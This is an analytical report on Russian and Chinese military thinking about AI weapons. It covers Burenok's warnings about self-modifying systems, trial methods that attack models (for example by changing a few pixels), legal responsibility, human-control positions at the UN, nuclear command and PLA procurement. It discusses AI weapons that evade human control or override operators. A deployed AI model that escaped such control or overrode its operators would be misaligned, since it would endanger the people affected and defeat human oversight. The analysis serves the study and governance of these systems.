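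Luzin worries more about the people who use these systems. He sees a risk that the armed forces will try to turn initiative and judgement into algorithms. Officers might follow the computer's recommendations to avoid responsibility, or ignore them in battle because they think its designers were out of touch with reality. Automation also lets headquarters manage small matters. In autumn 2020, the centre in Moscow directly managed the move of Russian peacekeepers bound for Nagorno-Karabakh from their base in the Volga region to an airfield. These problems can arise without AI, but officers could hand over more decisions to software that advises on more subjects.

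### What Burenok means by AI

Vasily Burenok, the leading Russian theorist of military AI, is a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He once headed the defence ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies how to develop and buy weapons. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews Burenok's April 2021 article in *Voennaya Mysl*.

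Burenok complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call any device with a simple program AI. He defines AI as a computer's ability to make decisions in varied and rapidly changing situations, as a person does, even when information is incomplete. Such a system learns and adapts, and it can reprogram itself when it meets a situation its designers did not plan a response for. By this definition, a drone that flies between preset points is automated, not AI, however modern it is. The same is true of most target-recognition software, if engineers train it once and freeze it before it enters service.

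AI is useful in war because it can leave its programmed algorithm, but this also makes its reliability harder to establish. Testers can compare an ASU with its written rules, but no written rule gives the correct response to a situation nobody foresaw. An AI system may also change after its trials. If an army fields twenty robotic vehicles and lets each learn from its own missions, they will soon be running twenty different programs, all different from the one that passed the trials. Burenok ends the article by warning that letting any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path" for the designer and for humanity.

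He expects AI to be easier to build for weapons than for command, because a weapon has a narrower task. He argues that situations in war do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for every command decision, and automation can only prepare information for the commander. This is a good argument against fixed rules, and it also counts against learning systems, which need past examples that resemble the current situation.

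Fink lists five tasks that Burenok considers unsolved: organising knowledge about political and military threats, modelling human reasoning about combat, planning operations from many kinds of incoming data, keeping systems learning while they work, and enabling them to converse in ordinary language, including when someone in mortal danger gives an informal order. Language models can now handle ordinary conversation routinely, but an order half-heard over a jammed radio is harder to interpret. Burenok describes these as problems for both Russia and the rest of the world. He discusses American programmes but, as Fink notes, avoids comparing them with Russian ones, so readers cannot tell from the list how far any Russian project has progressed.

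### Eight problems of using AI lawfully

Later that year, Burenok turned a talk at the Army-2021 forum into an article for his academy's journal, *Izvestiya RARAN*. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021) lists eight problems, most of them obstacles to using AI within the laws of war. Several concern "strong" AI, by which Burenok means AI close to the human mind.

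| Problem | Burenok's question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | How can a system contain and obey every limit that the laws of war impose? | Law, reliability |
| The "judge" | Who answers for a war crime if the AI made the decision? | Responsibility, control |
| The "bad parent" | How can states stop outlaw governments or terrorists from building AI that ignores the law? | Proliferation |
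| Hacking | How can developers guarantee protection against malicious code? | Reliability, control |
| "Mental stability" | What if jamming, radiation, blast or bullets drive a strong AI mad? | Reliability |
| "Bad upbringing" | How can developers keep a system's self-improvement within permitted limits? | Control, reliability |
| Humane behaviour | How will AI spare medics, the wounded and those surrendering, and tell fighters from others in the same place? | Law, reliability |
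| Motivation | Why would soldiers improve their skills if AI does most of the work? | Human ability to supervise |

Burenok addresses control most directly when he discusses whom a judge should hold responsible. Some specialists want to hold the commander responsible, but Burenok questions this because the commander "cannot control" the system, especially one with strong AI. Writers in *PLA Daily* treat the commander's responsibility as a reason to trust human command, while Burenok doubts that it is fair to assign that responsibility at all and sees no obvious solution. One reply is that the commander still chooses whether to switch the system on. But it is fair to hold commanders responsible for that choice only if they have some idea of how often the system fails, which trials would have to establish.

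Burenok discusses mental stability in a kind of AI that he says does not exist, but the underlying problem also affects simple software. If a fragment cracks a robot's camera, the robot's recognition program may wrongly detect an enemy in every frame. A tester could study such failures on an ordinary range with a damaged lens, a jammer and a vibrating platform.

His evidence that current machines break the law is weak. He cites a Pakistani defence ministry figure of at least 67 civilians killed in 317 American drone strikes since 2008, and a claim by the organisation Reprieve that strikes in Yemen and Pakistan killed 28 civilians for every terrorist. The two figures are hard to reconcile. More importantly, people flew those drones and chose the targets, so the deaths are evidence about decisions people made remotely.

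Burenok also dismisses the US defence department's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism for putting them into practice. He lists four of the five principles the department adopted in February 2020, leaving out reliability, under which it promises to test systems throughout their lives. His criticism was reasonable in 2021 because that principle didn't set out how to do the testing, but the department has since published guidance on this. He wants every country, including Russia, to be covered by an international agreement and national rules on how to develop, test and accept military AI. He writes that no convincing rules or technical solutions yet exist.

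### A horizon of 10 to 15 years

Denis Galkin and Andrei Stepanov wrote about the safety of AI in military systems in the same issue of *Voennaya Mysl* as Burenok's article. The Russian word in their title, *bezopasnost*, means both safety and security, as the Chinese *anquan* does. Puranen and Kukkola cite the article partly for its bearing on strategic stability, which includes nuclear command and early warning, so its scope is apparently broader than robot malfunctions. In 2023 Roman Durnev, Anastasia Guseva and Aleksei Kladukhin argued in *Izvestiya RARAN* for assessing the risks of AI technologies.

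Puranen and Kukkola cite the two articles together for the views that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop and that talk of "terminator" androids is unrealistic. The robots would therefore arrive between 2031 and 2036 if counted from 2021, or between 2033 and 2038 if counted from 2023. Both articles appeared before language models came into general use or soon afterwards, so these estimates are a poor guide to present expectations. But they do show that some Russian specialists did not think such robots were nearly ready when the full-scale war in Ukraine began.

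The agreement between these authors and Burenok carries less weight because Durnev and Burenok wrote an article on intelligent weapons together in 2018. Nikolaev and Abramov, of the Military University of Radioelectronics, have since proposed a set of risk indicators for using AI in the analytical work of military headquarters, and a procedure for calculating them.

### How to test a weapon that has learned

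Russian engineers discuss trials most concretely in *Armament and Economics*, an electronic journal on weapons development and procurement. In *The Principles of Weapon Samples Tests with the Use of Machine Learning*, Abrosimov (2024) looked for Russian rules on testing weapons that contain machine learning and found no accepted ones. The general standard on product trials dates from 1981. A 2020 standard on trust in AI lists useful things to check for, such as deliberately distorted training data, but gives no test methods. Abrosimov also read fourteen documents from the national committee on AI standards. Most define terms and explain how to assemble training data, and none sets out a common approach to trials.

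He calls his article "polemical notes", but he also draws on practical experience of testing complex defence systems, which gives his criticism some credibility. One of his complaints is that Russian authors translate the English "testing" as *testirovanie*, which means checking software, and then confuse it with *ispytaniya*, the trials that show whether a finished weapon has the characteristics its developer declared. A program that scores well on photographs may still fail such a trial.

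Abrosimov accepts that a trained weapon can always make mistakes and that nobody will ever test it in every condition of combat. He therefore wants testers to try to make it fail, both by using data that differs in kind from the training data and by attacking the model. Developers must tell the customer how the model works, so testers can use that knowledge to design the attacks. One such attack changes one or a few pixels of an image to make the system less confident that the image shows its own side's equipment.

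He also wants trials to check that a weapon won't do what it is forbidden to do. He estimates that there are at most a few dozen forbidden situations, so testers can test them all. They would order a robot to fire on its own side, or a drone to climb above its permitted altitude, and the machine should refuse, stop and report. They would also cut a drone's radio link for a long time and watch whether it retraces its route to the launch point. These trials come closer to testing control than anything in the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's test procedure.

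The proposal has two problems. The machine can break a single rule on the list, such as "do not fire on your own side", in many ways, for example when friendly soldiers are covered in mud or riding in a captured truck. Letting the machine refuse orders also puts its judgement above the operator's. If the enemy has captured a Russian tank and the robot identifies it as friendly, the robot will refuse a sensible order to attack it.

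Abrosimov considers the ability to separate "own" from "alien" the most important one to test. He wants testers to measure harm to the environment and to the force's own equipment and personnel. He does not list harm to civilians, although most of Burenok's legal worries concern people who belong to neither side's forces.

Another of Abrosimov's principles is that missing an important event is worse than a false alarm. Whether this is right depends on what the alarm does. Suppose a sentry robot meets 10 saboteurs and 2,000 harmless people in a year. A more sensitive setting might catch all 10 saboteurs instead of 8, but raise false alarms from 1 per cent of harmless people (20) to 5 per cent (100). The 80 extra false alarms matter little if each one only sends a guard to look, but if the robot opens fire at every alarm, the new setting kills 80 more harmless people to stop two more saboteurs.

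Machine-learning models do not provide explanations for their decisions, so Abrosimov proposes adding a group of experts to the state trials commission to agree on whether the weapon's decisions were correct. The experts can catch an absurd decision, but they cannot tell from a correct decision alone whether it was reached for a good reason.

Researchers at ERA, a military research centre in Anapa, had reported a related gap a year earlier. In *A Functional-Cognitive Approach to Testing AI Technologies in Ground Robotic Systems*, Zayara, Nazarov and Zaitseva (2023) write that acceptance trials of ground robots concentrate on performance characteristics. They propose treating AI as a complex ability that testers break down into parts. For driving, these might include noticing a ditch, judging its width and choosing a way round.

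### A pass mark of 0.9

Gorsky, Polushkin and Ermolenko (2024), in *An Integrated Approach to Artificial Intelligence Systems Testing*, go further and give formulas and a pass mark. They combine computer simulations, trials on a prepared range and trials in natural conditions. Simulations can cover many situations cheaply and safely but may be unrealistic. Trials in natural conditions are realistic but expensive and dangerous. For a system tested in all three ways, they suggest weights of 0.15 for simulation, 0.4 for the range and 0.45 for natural conditions. A robot that gets past obstacles in 85, 90 and 80 per cent of attempts respectively would have a combined result of just under 0.85.

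Evaluators then calculate one score for recognising objects, one for moving past obstacles and one for locking on to targets. A system passes if all three scores are at least 0.9. If a score is between 0.8 and 0.9, the testers repeat that part, and if any score is lower, the system fails.

A serious weakness of the scheme is that the recognition score comes from simulation alone, which Gorsky and colleagues themselves rate low for accuracy and realism. A weapon could therefore pass without anyone checking outdoors how well it tells targets from other objects, although testers would check how well it drives.

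Averaging also lets speed make up for missed targets, because the target-lock score is weighted 70 per cent on success and 30 per cent on time. A system that locks on to 87 per cent of targets, using 2 per cent of the time allowed, scores 0.903 and passes. A system that locks on to 97 per cent but takes half the time allowed scores 0.829 and has to repeat the test, although it misses fewer than a quarter as many targets. A commander facing fast missiles might prefer the quicker system, but the slower one would usually be better for a robot that guards a road.

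The figures in their worked example are assumptions, and experts set the weights. Gorsky and colleagues explain that a long time should lower the score, but they forget to reverse the time figure and also swap the weights for time and speed. Applying their own rules correctly lowers the score for movement past passable obstacles from 0.795 to 0.705, and the overall movement score from 0.857 to about 0.82. The robot would have to repeat the test either way. Like the faulty formula in the Chinese standard, these errors suggest that nobody had yet used the method much.

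### Two papers from Penza

In 2025 the Penza journal *Reliability and Quality of Complex Systems* published two papers on AI in weapons. One of them has two authors from the Penza branch of a military logistics academy.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Issues of Reliability and Quality of Robotics*, by Godunov, Shishkov and colleagues, sets out to assess the reliability of AI in combat. They say they used open reports of surveys among developers and users, together with reports on robots, but they give no survey results, number of trials or failure rate. Most of the paper consists of definitions, including six levels of AI from a calculator to a superhuman machine, and lists of possible uses. Its firmest figures are for hardware, such as the tracked robot Karakal, which carries 500 kilograms, has a range of 150 kilometres and can be controlled from two kilometres away.

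Godunov and colleagues define reliable AI as AI that works stably and predictably in varied uses, and they call for testing it in the specific combat scenarios it will face. They also say that a system becomes more reliable if it can correct its own algorithms from new data, an ability Burenok considers dangerous. Either view can be right, depending on the data. A vehicle will drive better after learning that snow hides ditches but worse after learning from enemy decoys, and only another test can show whether it has improved.

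The other paper, Prokofiev's *Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems* (2025), comes from a civilian university. It describes seven ways autonomous weapons could cause disaster, including cheap swarms, wars too fast for people to follow and accidents in complex systems. Prokofiev draws mainly on Western research, especially publications by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and a RAND survey. He says he relies on expert opinion partly because many developments are secret.

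Prokofiev says the survey figures come from 29 specialists in military AI, but 0.76 per cent of respondents gave no answer to one question. That would be about a fifth of one person in a group of 29, so that result must come from a larger group. On another question, 31 per cent agreed that autonomous weapons make mistakes more often than people, and 40 per cent disagreed. These answers are opinions and do not measure how often any weapon is wrong.

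Prokofiev's discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, is more useful. He argues that more accurate systems may make the problem worse, because people who trust a machine notice fewer of its failures. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and wary operators catch 60, leaving 40. A more accurate program makes 50 errors in the same number of decisions, but its trusting operators catch 5, leaving 45. The more accurate program would do better in a trial of the software alone, so testers need to include the operators.

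He also observes that states have reasons to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are, to impress opponents and their own public. An opponent who believes them may spend more on military AI and start an arms race. Foreign readers of Russian and Chinese announcements could make the same mistake.

Neither Penza paper measures the reliability of a Russian system. Even Burenok's *On the Prospects for Developing Armaments* (2024) relies on open sources to analyse how weapons performed in the war in Ukraine. Russian engineers may well have better data, but they do not publish it in these journals.

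### How Russian and Chinese expectations differ

In December 2025, Puranen and Kukkola published the broadest comparison of the two literatures. They collected Russian articles from a database of military and security periodicals, and Chinese books, academic papers and newspaper essays, covering January 2014 to October 2024. They grouped what the writers said about AI into themes, then reduced these to seven Russian and six Chinese "core assumptions". They did not count how many writers hold each view, so a core assumption is the researchers' judgement of what matters in a debate. In the table, a dash means that a subject is not a core assumption, although some writers may discuss it.

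| Subject | Russian assumption | Chinese assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI will "intellectualise" command and control | AI will transform the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons |
| Machines | Robots will fill the battlefield | Unmanned and autonomous weapons will do more of the fighting |
| Information | Information superiority is central to success | War will move into the "cognitive domain", where the side with superior intelligence prevails |
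| Military power | AI will change its quality | AI will transform its nature and let China overtake its rivals |
| Stronger opponents | AI offers an inexpensive, asymmetric response | – |
| Deterrence | AI affects nuclear and strategic stability | – |
| Sovereignty | A great power needs its own AI | – |
| Organisation | – | Flexible groups of people and machines will replace traditional units |
| Peace and war | – | AI will also serve economic, cyber and psychological pressure short of open war |

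None of the thirteen assumptions is about AI failing. In this comparison, warnings appear as qualifications to larger hopes, and the Russian habit of expressing those hopes as numbers can hide the warnings altogether. Some Russian authors expect AI to make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, and others include it in calculations of the balance of forces. A planner who assumes a fivefold gain will count ten guns as fifty. If jamming disables the software, they will be only as effective as ten ordinary guns, or less effective if the crews have forgotten how to aim without it.

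The two literatures differ most clearly over command. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role and rarely endorse merging people and machines, while Chinese authors expect "hybrid intelligence", in which people and machines think together. Long experience with ASUs may help explain the Russian view, since an ASU has always prepared information for a human decision-maker. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Essence, Operating Principles, Application Areas*, also give a moral reason, arguing that AI cannot replace a human intellect that includes spiritual and ethical judgement. Not all Russian authors limit AI to a supporting role, as Godunov and colleagues list removing people from the control of weapons among its uses, alongside advising them.

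This difference affects what each force would need to test. If AI only advises, engineers can compare its advice with known cases and separately observe whether commanders accept bad advice. A hybrid of commander and machine produces no separate advice, so testers would have to evaluate the pair together, and again whenever the commander changes posts or the software learns something new.

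## Russian legal writing and official policy on human control

Burenok saw no obvious answer to whom a judge should hold responsible if a military machine decides to commit a war crime. Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, took up the same problem in an article in the eighth issue of *Voennaya Mysl* for 2022 (English translation in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, 2022). He found that Russia had almost no law on military AI. Three years later, Russia told the UN Secretary-General that its legislation "fully provides for" the principles on AI weapons that states had agreed in 2019.

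### Glukhov on the gap in Russian law

Glukhov writes that Russian law describes the use of handguns in more detail than that of smart machines. General rules on weapons and liability for harm apply to military robots, but no rule specifically addresses machines that make their own decisions. He adds that regulation is especially weak in published acts, so secret orders may fill part of the gap. He also writes that neither international law nor Russian legislation requires a person to pull the trigger or approve the decision when a robot takes lethal action.

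Glukhov's argument depends on how independent the machines are. He adopts Burenok's distinction between AI and automated control systems, and adds that the operator of an AI robot sets only the final goal and leaves the steps to the machine. To support Burenok's idea of a program that changes itself, he cites the presidential decree of October 2019 that approved Russia's national AI strategy. The decree's definition of AI includes self-learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. He infers that a program will eventually differ from the one its makers installed, even though nobody has changed it.

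His argument is weaker than he thinks, because a definition in a strategy cannot establish how a weapon behaves, and engineers can freeze a program before it enters service. His Russian examples don't fit the argument either. When the Uran-9 and Nerekhta ground robots hit their targets in exercises in 2021, operators controlled them in real time from 1.5 kilometres away. His examples of machines killing without human intervention are Turkish drones in Libya and the shooting of an Iranian nuclear scientist, both in 2020, and accounts of both are disputed.

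Glukhov also confuses two ways of classifying robots. He divides them into those with a fixed program, those under an operator's control and those with AI, and then presents the categories "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as the Western version of the same division. But a naval mine follows a fixed program and explodes without anyone's approval, so it is out of the loop even though it has no AI, and a law that covered only AI weapons would not apply to it.

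### Who answers for harm

Article 54 of the Russian constitution protects people from punishment for an act that was not an offence when they committed it. Glukhov reasons that without rules on using AI weapons, there are none to break, so nobody can be liable. This goes too far, because Russian criminal law punishes breaches of the laws of war, as Gerald Mako of Cambridge University notes in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). An officer who sent a robot to kill prisoners could be liable under that law even if no statute mentions robots.

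The gap is more serious when nobody intended the harm. Suppose a sentry robot learns over a month of patrols that people who run from it are usually saboteurs, and then shoots a farmer who runs. Glukhov argues that the developer cannot answer for a program that has changed since delivery, and that the operator cannot fully control a machine whose rules he does not know. That leaves the commander who chose to use a robot that learns, but Glukhov doesn't settle on any of the three. He wants legislation to divide responsibility among the state, the military command and the manufacturer, and to deal separately with technical failures that no operator caused.

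In 2021 Russia amended its weapons law to class weapons as a "source of increased danger", and Russian civil law generally makes the owner of such a source pay for harm even without fault. The farmer's family might therefore win compensation from the state even if no individual were charged. Glukhov concedes that the weapons law covers only a small part of what the armed forces use, though he thinks tanks and torpedoes deserve the label even more than the weapons it covers.

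### The rules Glukhov proposes

Glukhov ends by listing what legislation should cover. He wants the law to specify which decisions only a person may make, which weapons may never carry AI, and who may own military AI. He also wants it to ensure that owners and regulators receive objective information about what a system does.

Another rule would define when AI may act without waiting for the operator. His example is defending a command post from an approaching missile or drone. He leaves open whether AI may act alone in an attack or use cyber weapons. The case for letting AI act alone is weaker in an attack, because an attacker often chooses when to strike and can wait for a person to approve, while a defender may have only seconds.

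AI should also break off an attack when an enemy soldier shows a white flag or raises his hands, or when the target is a wounded soldier or a non-combatant. This rule would protect only people whom the software recognises as surrendering, wounded or non-combatant. To make it useful, testers would have to measure how often a robot recognises them in difficult cases, such as a man surrendering at dusk with one arm in a sling.

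The best proposal is Glukhov's, that the law should define when an operator may reject a software recommendation without being penalised. He does not want operators reduced to Pavlov's dog with a weapon, pressing whatever button the machine suggests. Suppose an officer rejects a strike on a lorry, and the lorry turns out to carry rockets that kill ten soldiers. The inquiry will have a record that the software was right and the officer overruled it. If he had approved the strike and the lorry had carried refugees, he could have blamed the software. An officer in that position will approve nearly everything, which is close to what Luzin feared from automated control systems.

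Glukhov thinks that the state that wins the race to create AI will gain a critical military advantage, and he does not propose slowing down. He also thinks that any delay in a decision can lead to defeat. An operator who uses his right to disagree causes such a delay.

### The ministry's 2022 concept

The Defence Ministry adopted its concept for AI weapons in the same year that Glukhov's article appeared. Russia's 2025 submission gives the concept's title, which refers to developing and using "weapons systems with AI technologies", but does not describe its contents. Mako calls the concept a set of internal guidelines on human accountability but does not quote it. Glukhov does not mention it, perhaps because the ministry had not yet adopted it when he wrote.

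At least part of the concept may be public. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) mentions a ministry document, released in March 2023, that "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI. He calls it the only official public document on AI across the military. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a working paper that Russia filed that year with the expert group on autonomous weapons. The two may be the same text, which may be the concept or a version of it.

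Neither Bendett nor Mako reports the details that would matter most to an outsider: which weapons the concept covers, which officer must approve a strike, and how reliable a system must be before it enters service. Russia's submission refers to "administrative documents and training programs" on the laws of war but does not describe them. Russia also says it reviews new weapons for legality, but holds that no state has to publish the results.

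The ministry can also use a concept to direct how its departments develop a weapon, but a concept, unlike a law, cannot create an offence or let the farmer's family sue. This helps explain how Glukhov could find almost no law while the government considers its legislation complete. The 2019 principles are general statements about matters such as human control and state responsibility, and a country can claim to satisfy them with its ordinary criminal code.

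### A tool for commanders, and what may follow

According to Bendett's summary of their statements, ministry officials present AI as a tool that should give people more information and process it faster without replacing them, and they say the human commander always makes the final decision. Some in the ministry add that a neural network is trained on experts' knowledge and the contents of manuals, so it would miss the risky, inventive solutions that a commander finds under pressure. They argue that a person's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Like the argument from creativity in *PLA Daily*, this one has weakened as AI has improved.

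Other Russian military writers go further. They expect that the "intellectualization" of weapons and tactics will eventually leave people mainly to monitor the battlefield, analyse decisions robots have made and supervise the issuing of attack commands. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for new military technology, said robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Some Russian experts think the armed forces intend to hand combat decisions entirely to machines.

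The official line and these forecasts can both be sincere, because the official line describes the present and the forecasts describe the future. Ministry researchers describe goal-setting as a human task today but expect people to transfer more functions to machines as AI improves. But weapons stay in service for decades, so an official who orders a drone now has to decide whether to include a mode that lets it attack without human approval, even if nobody plans to use that mode yet.

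### Human control without a treaty

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In a 2024 submission, Russia called human control an important constraint on such weapons. It said a weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. It also said each state should decide which forms of control to use, and that these need not involve direct control.

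Russia lists eight ways to exercise control. They include trained operators, tests in real conditions, the ability to intervene in time, and limits on targets, area and duration. The list also includes greater reliability and supervision of production and disposal. Supervising production is useful, but it gives the supervisor no say in whom a weapon attacks.

Russia's official policy takes a firmer position on responsibility than Glukhov does. It holds responsible the official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use, and requires that official to have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. This rule is clear for a weapon that behaves predictably. If the weapon learns, Burenok's objection applies again, because the official may be unable to know what it will do.

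Russia opposes a treaty, arguing that the existing laws of war already apply, that states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and that machines may make fewer mistakes than operators. It lists operators' "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human causes of harm. Such attitudes can lead a person to attack civilians or to refuse an order to attack them. Glukhov counts mercy among the things only a human is capable of.

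In a 2026 presentation on military AI, V. B. Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy gives more practical reasons against a ban. He argues that states do not trust each other and that nobody could verify compliance. The verification problem is serious because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's casing whether its software waits for human approval, and the owner could change the setting after the inspection. But states accept rules on the treatment of prisoners, which nobody can verify in advance either.

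In a June 2026 position paper, Russia asked states to keep "reliability, explainability and traceability" out of the discussion, calling these categories subjective and non-legal. But in the same paper it lists reliability as an advantage of AI and as a means of human control. Russia presumably wants reliable weapons but does not want other states to set the standard. Abrosimov and other Russian engineers are trying to find ways for a trials commission to measure reliability.

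Russia also defended its position by voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. According to Kozyulin, it was one of five states opposed, while 164 voted in favor and China abstained. The convention's expert group still adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report went to a review conference in Geneva in November, where Russia delayed the opening in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

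*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. At about two in the morning during the last session, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

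The states therefore agreed on 21 November to develop an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Løvold favours a treaty and heard some of these details second-hand, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

### What control would mean for one loitering munition

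A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. Suppose an officer launches one at 14:00 to search farmland for air defence radars for forty minutes. A reconnaissance drone had detected no civilians there at 13:30. At 14:20 a farm lorry with a water tank drives into the area, and at 14:25 the munition's software misidentifies it as a radar vehicle.

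| Human control means | What happens at 14:25 | If the enemy has jammed the link | What a force could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | The operator studies the picture and may recognise the lorry | The munition attacks nothing, including real radars | Make only as many attacks as its operators can examine |
| Setting the mission | The munition hits the lorry | The munition hits the lorry | Launch a hundred munitions that have no radio link |
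| Being able to stop it | The munition hits the lorry unless the operator cancels within ten seconds | The munition breaks off or attacks, as its designers chose | Have one operator watch many munitions |

When ministry officials say that the commander makes the final decision, they seem to mean that someone approves each strike. Russia's UN submissions set a weaker standard, which does not require direct control and places responsibility on the official who assigns the mission. Mako concludes that in Russia's view a commander can keep control through mission planning and the power to abort. Kozyulin likewise writes that control may be indirect, but that operators must be able to stop a mission in an emergency.

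Even a person's power to abort is not firmly guaranteed. Russia's wording would allow an "upper-level control system", which could be another computer, to intervene instead of a person. The June 2026 paper lists intervention and deactivation only among "possible methods" of control, though it refers readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles.

Russia also states in that submission that control rests on "all information available at the moment this decision is made". It does not specify whether the decision is the launch order or the decision to dive, and the two readings would produce different weapons. Under the first, the officer has exercised control properly, because the lorry arrived twenty minutes after the order. Under the second, someone has to look at the lorry before the weapon dives.

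The talks might not cover the munition, because Russia's 2024 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance", and a loitering munition is arguably ordnance. Kozyulin does not seem to read the definition this way, since he lists the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition, among the precursors of autonomous weapons. The 2025 and 2026 papers use a wider term, weapons systems with AI technologies, which would include the munition.

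Strict human control would not make deliberate attacks on civilians lawful. Mako notes that Russian operators in Ukraine have had real-time control of drones that carried out such attacks.

### AI and nuclear command

Russian specialists describe a stricter arrangement for nuclear weapons. In a survey for the Russian International Affairs Council in about 2019, Stefanovich, who studies arms control at a Russian Academy of Sciences institute, reported that elements of AI already supported management decisions about the strategic nuclear forces. Some of the research he cites is modest, such as a neural network for predicting how long missile components will last, which had its full-scale trial on civilian air conditioning.

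The early-warning system is a more consequential use of AI. Stefanovich expects AI to help judge an attack's scale, its source and the attacker's possible intentions, and to help prepare a response quickly. It could also help commanders move forces out of the way of incoming missiles and plan retaliation.

He also discusses Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack destroys the leadership. He treats a launch without human involvement as only theoretical, and writes that a human always remains in the decision-making chain. But he considers full automation technically feasible, and thinks that giving machines authority in advance "may well return to the agenda" if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorate rapidly. The human role in Perimeter is therefore a policy that a government could change in a crisis, when outsiders would be least able to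 detect the change.

Whether AI makes nuclear war less likely depends partly on what strategic stability means. According to Stefanovich, the Russian foreign ministry bases it on the ability to strike back with certainty. On that view, AI that helps missiles survive and get past defences would be stabilising. Kozyulin cites a Soviet-American statement of June 1990, which defined stability as the absence of incentives to strike first. By that definition, more accurate missiles could be destabilising, because an opponent who fears losing its own missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early. Stefanovich accepts that other states may misjudge Russia's forces, and wants nuclear modernisation to be a constant subject of talks.

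He worries more about officers who stay in the loop but judge a situation solely from a machine's conclusions. Kozyulin lists a similar danger, in which armed forces outsource command and intelligence to machines and leaders run short of time to decide. Stefanovich adds that an enemy could interfere with the systems that supply the data.

Suppose a satellite wrongly reports a missile launch, and the warning software uses that report to interpret faint radar echoes. The software then shows the duty officer two confirmations, from the satellite and the radar. The officer follows the rule of never relying on a single source, and a person approves every step, but both confirmations come from the same error. To give the officer a real check, the system's designers would have to make the software analyze the radar data without the satellite report before combining the two.

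## What is known of Chinese practice

China last fought a war in 1979, so analysts have no first-hand evidence of how well the PLA would fight. According to RAND (2025), scholars have tried to judge this from its doctrinal writings, training and exercises, with mixed results at best. Many experts who were impressed by Russia's modern weapons badly overestimated its ability to overrun Ukraine in 2022, and analysts could make the same mistake about China. The PLA also keeps its trial results secret, so outsiders cannot find out how often a Chinese target-recognition system is wrong or whether an officer has ever overruled one.

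The PLA advertises for suppliers, films its exercises, displays new weapons and publicises some of its regulations. Chinese leaders also make commitments to other governments. The advertisements are probably the best evidence of Chinese practice, because the PLA would get the wrong product if they were vague or boastful.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests using keywords and a language model, and read a large subset themselves. They counted virtual reality and data storage as AI-related, so 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was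 trying out prototypes and expected many to fail.

Some of the decision-support systems are for strategy. They would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest and political tension, and one would help commanders plan responses to major events. Others are for battle, including one that would automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location and another that would control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

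Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concern assessing damage after a strike. At sea, the PLA wants software that combines data from many sensors to follow ships, recognises submarines from sonar and helps torpedoes home in. On land, it wants to detect camouflaged people and help missiles pick out a target from the background. It also asks for algorithms that work out satellites' orbits, although the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor observes. Many sensing requests are more routine, such as mapping normal ocean noise, salinity and shipping traffic so that anything unusual stands out.

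The request for controlling 80 aircraft shows how purchases can affect human control. If each aircraft reported a possible target every twenty minutes, the group would report four a minute, and an officer approving every attack alone would have fifteen seconds for each. The PLA could use more officers or let the software make more of the decisions, but CSET does not report which the PLA intended.

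### Accuracy, explanation and approval

CSET reports no PLA accuracy figure for targeting software, and no requirement that any system show the basis for its output or wait for human approval. Such contract requirements could reflect the specialists' worries about trust, for example by setting the accuracy a target recogniser must reach in fog. The only accuracy figures that CSET reports are for face-recognition cameras, in its discussion of security at military sites. The PLA asked for fewer than one "erroneous capture" in ten million, and for up to 97 per cent accuracy when a camera sees a face from 60 degrees to the side.

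That is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't care. CSET set out to describe what the PLA wants to buy and may have left such clauses out. Some requests evidently did contain data-quality requirements, because CSET used them to decide whether unclear requests concerned targeting. Face recognition is also an established product with standard measures, whereas there is no agreed accuracy figure for software that predicts unrest. A rule on human approval would more naturally appear in a weapon contract, and these documents include no contracts for major weapons.

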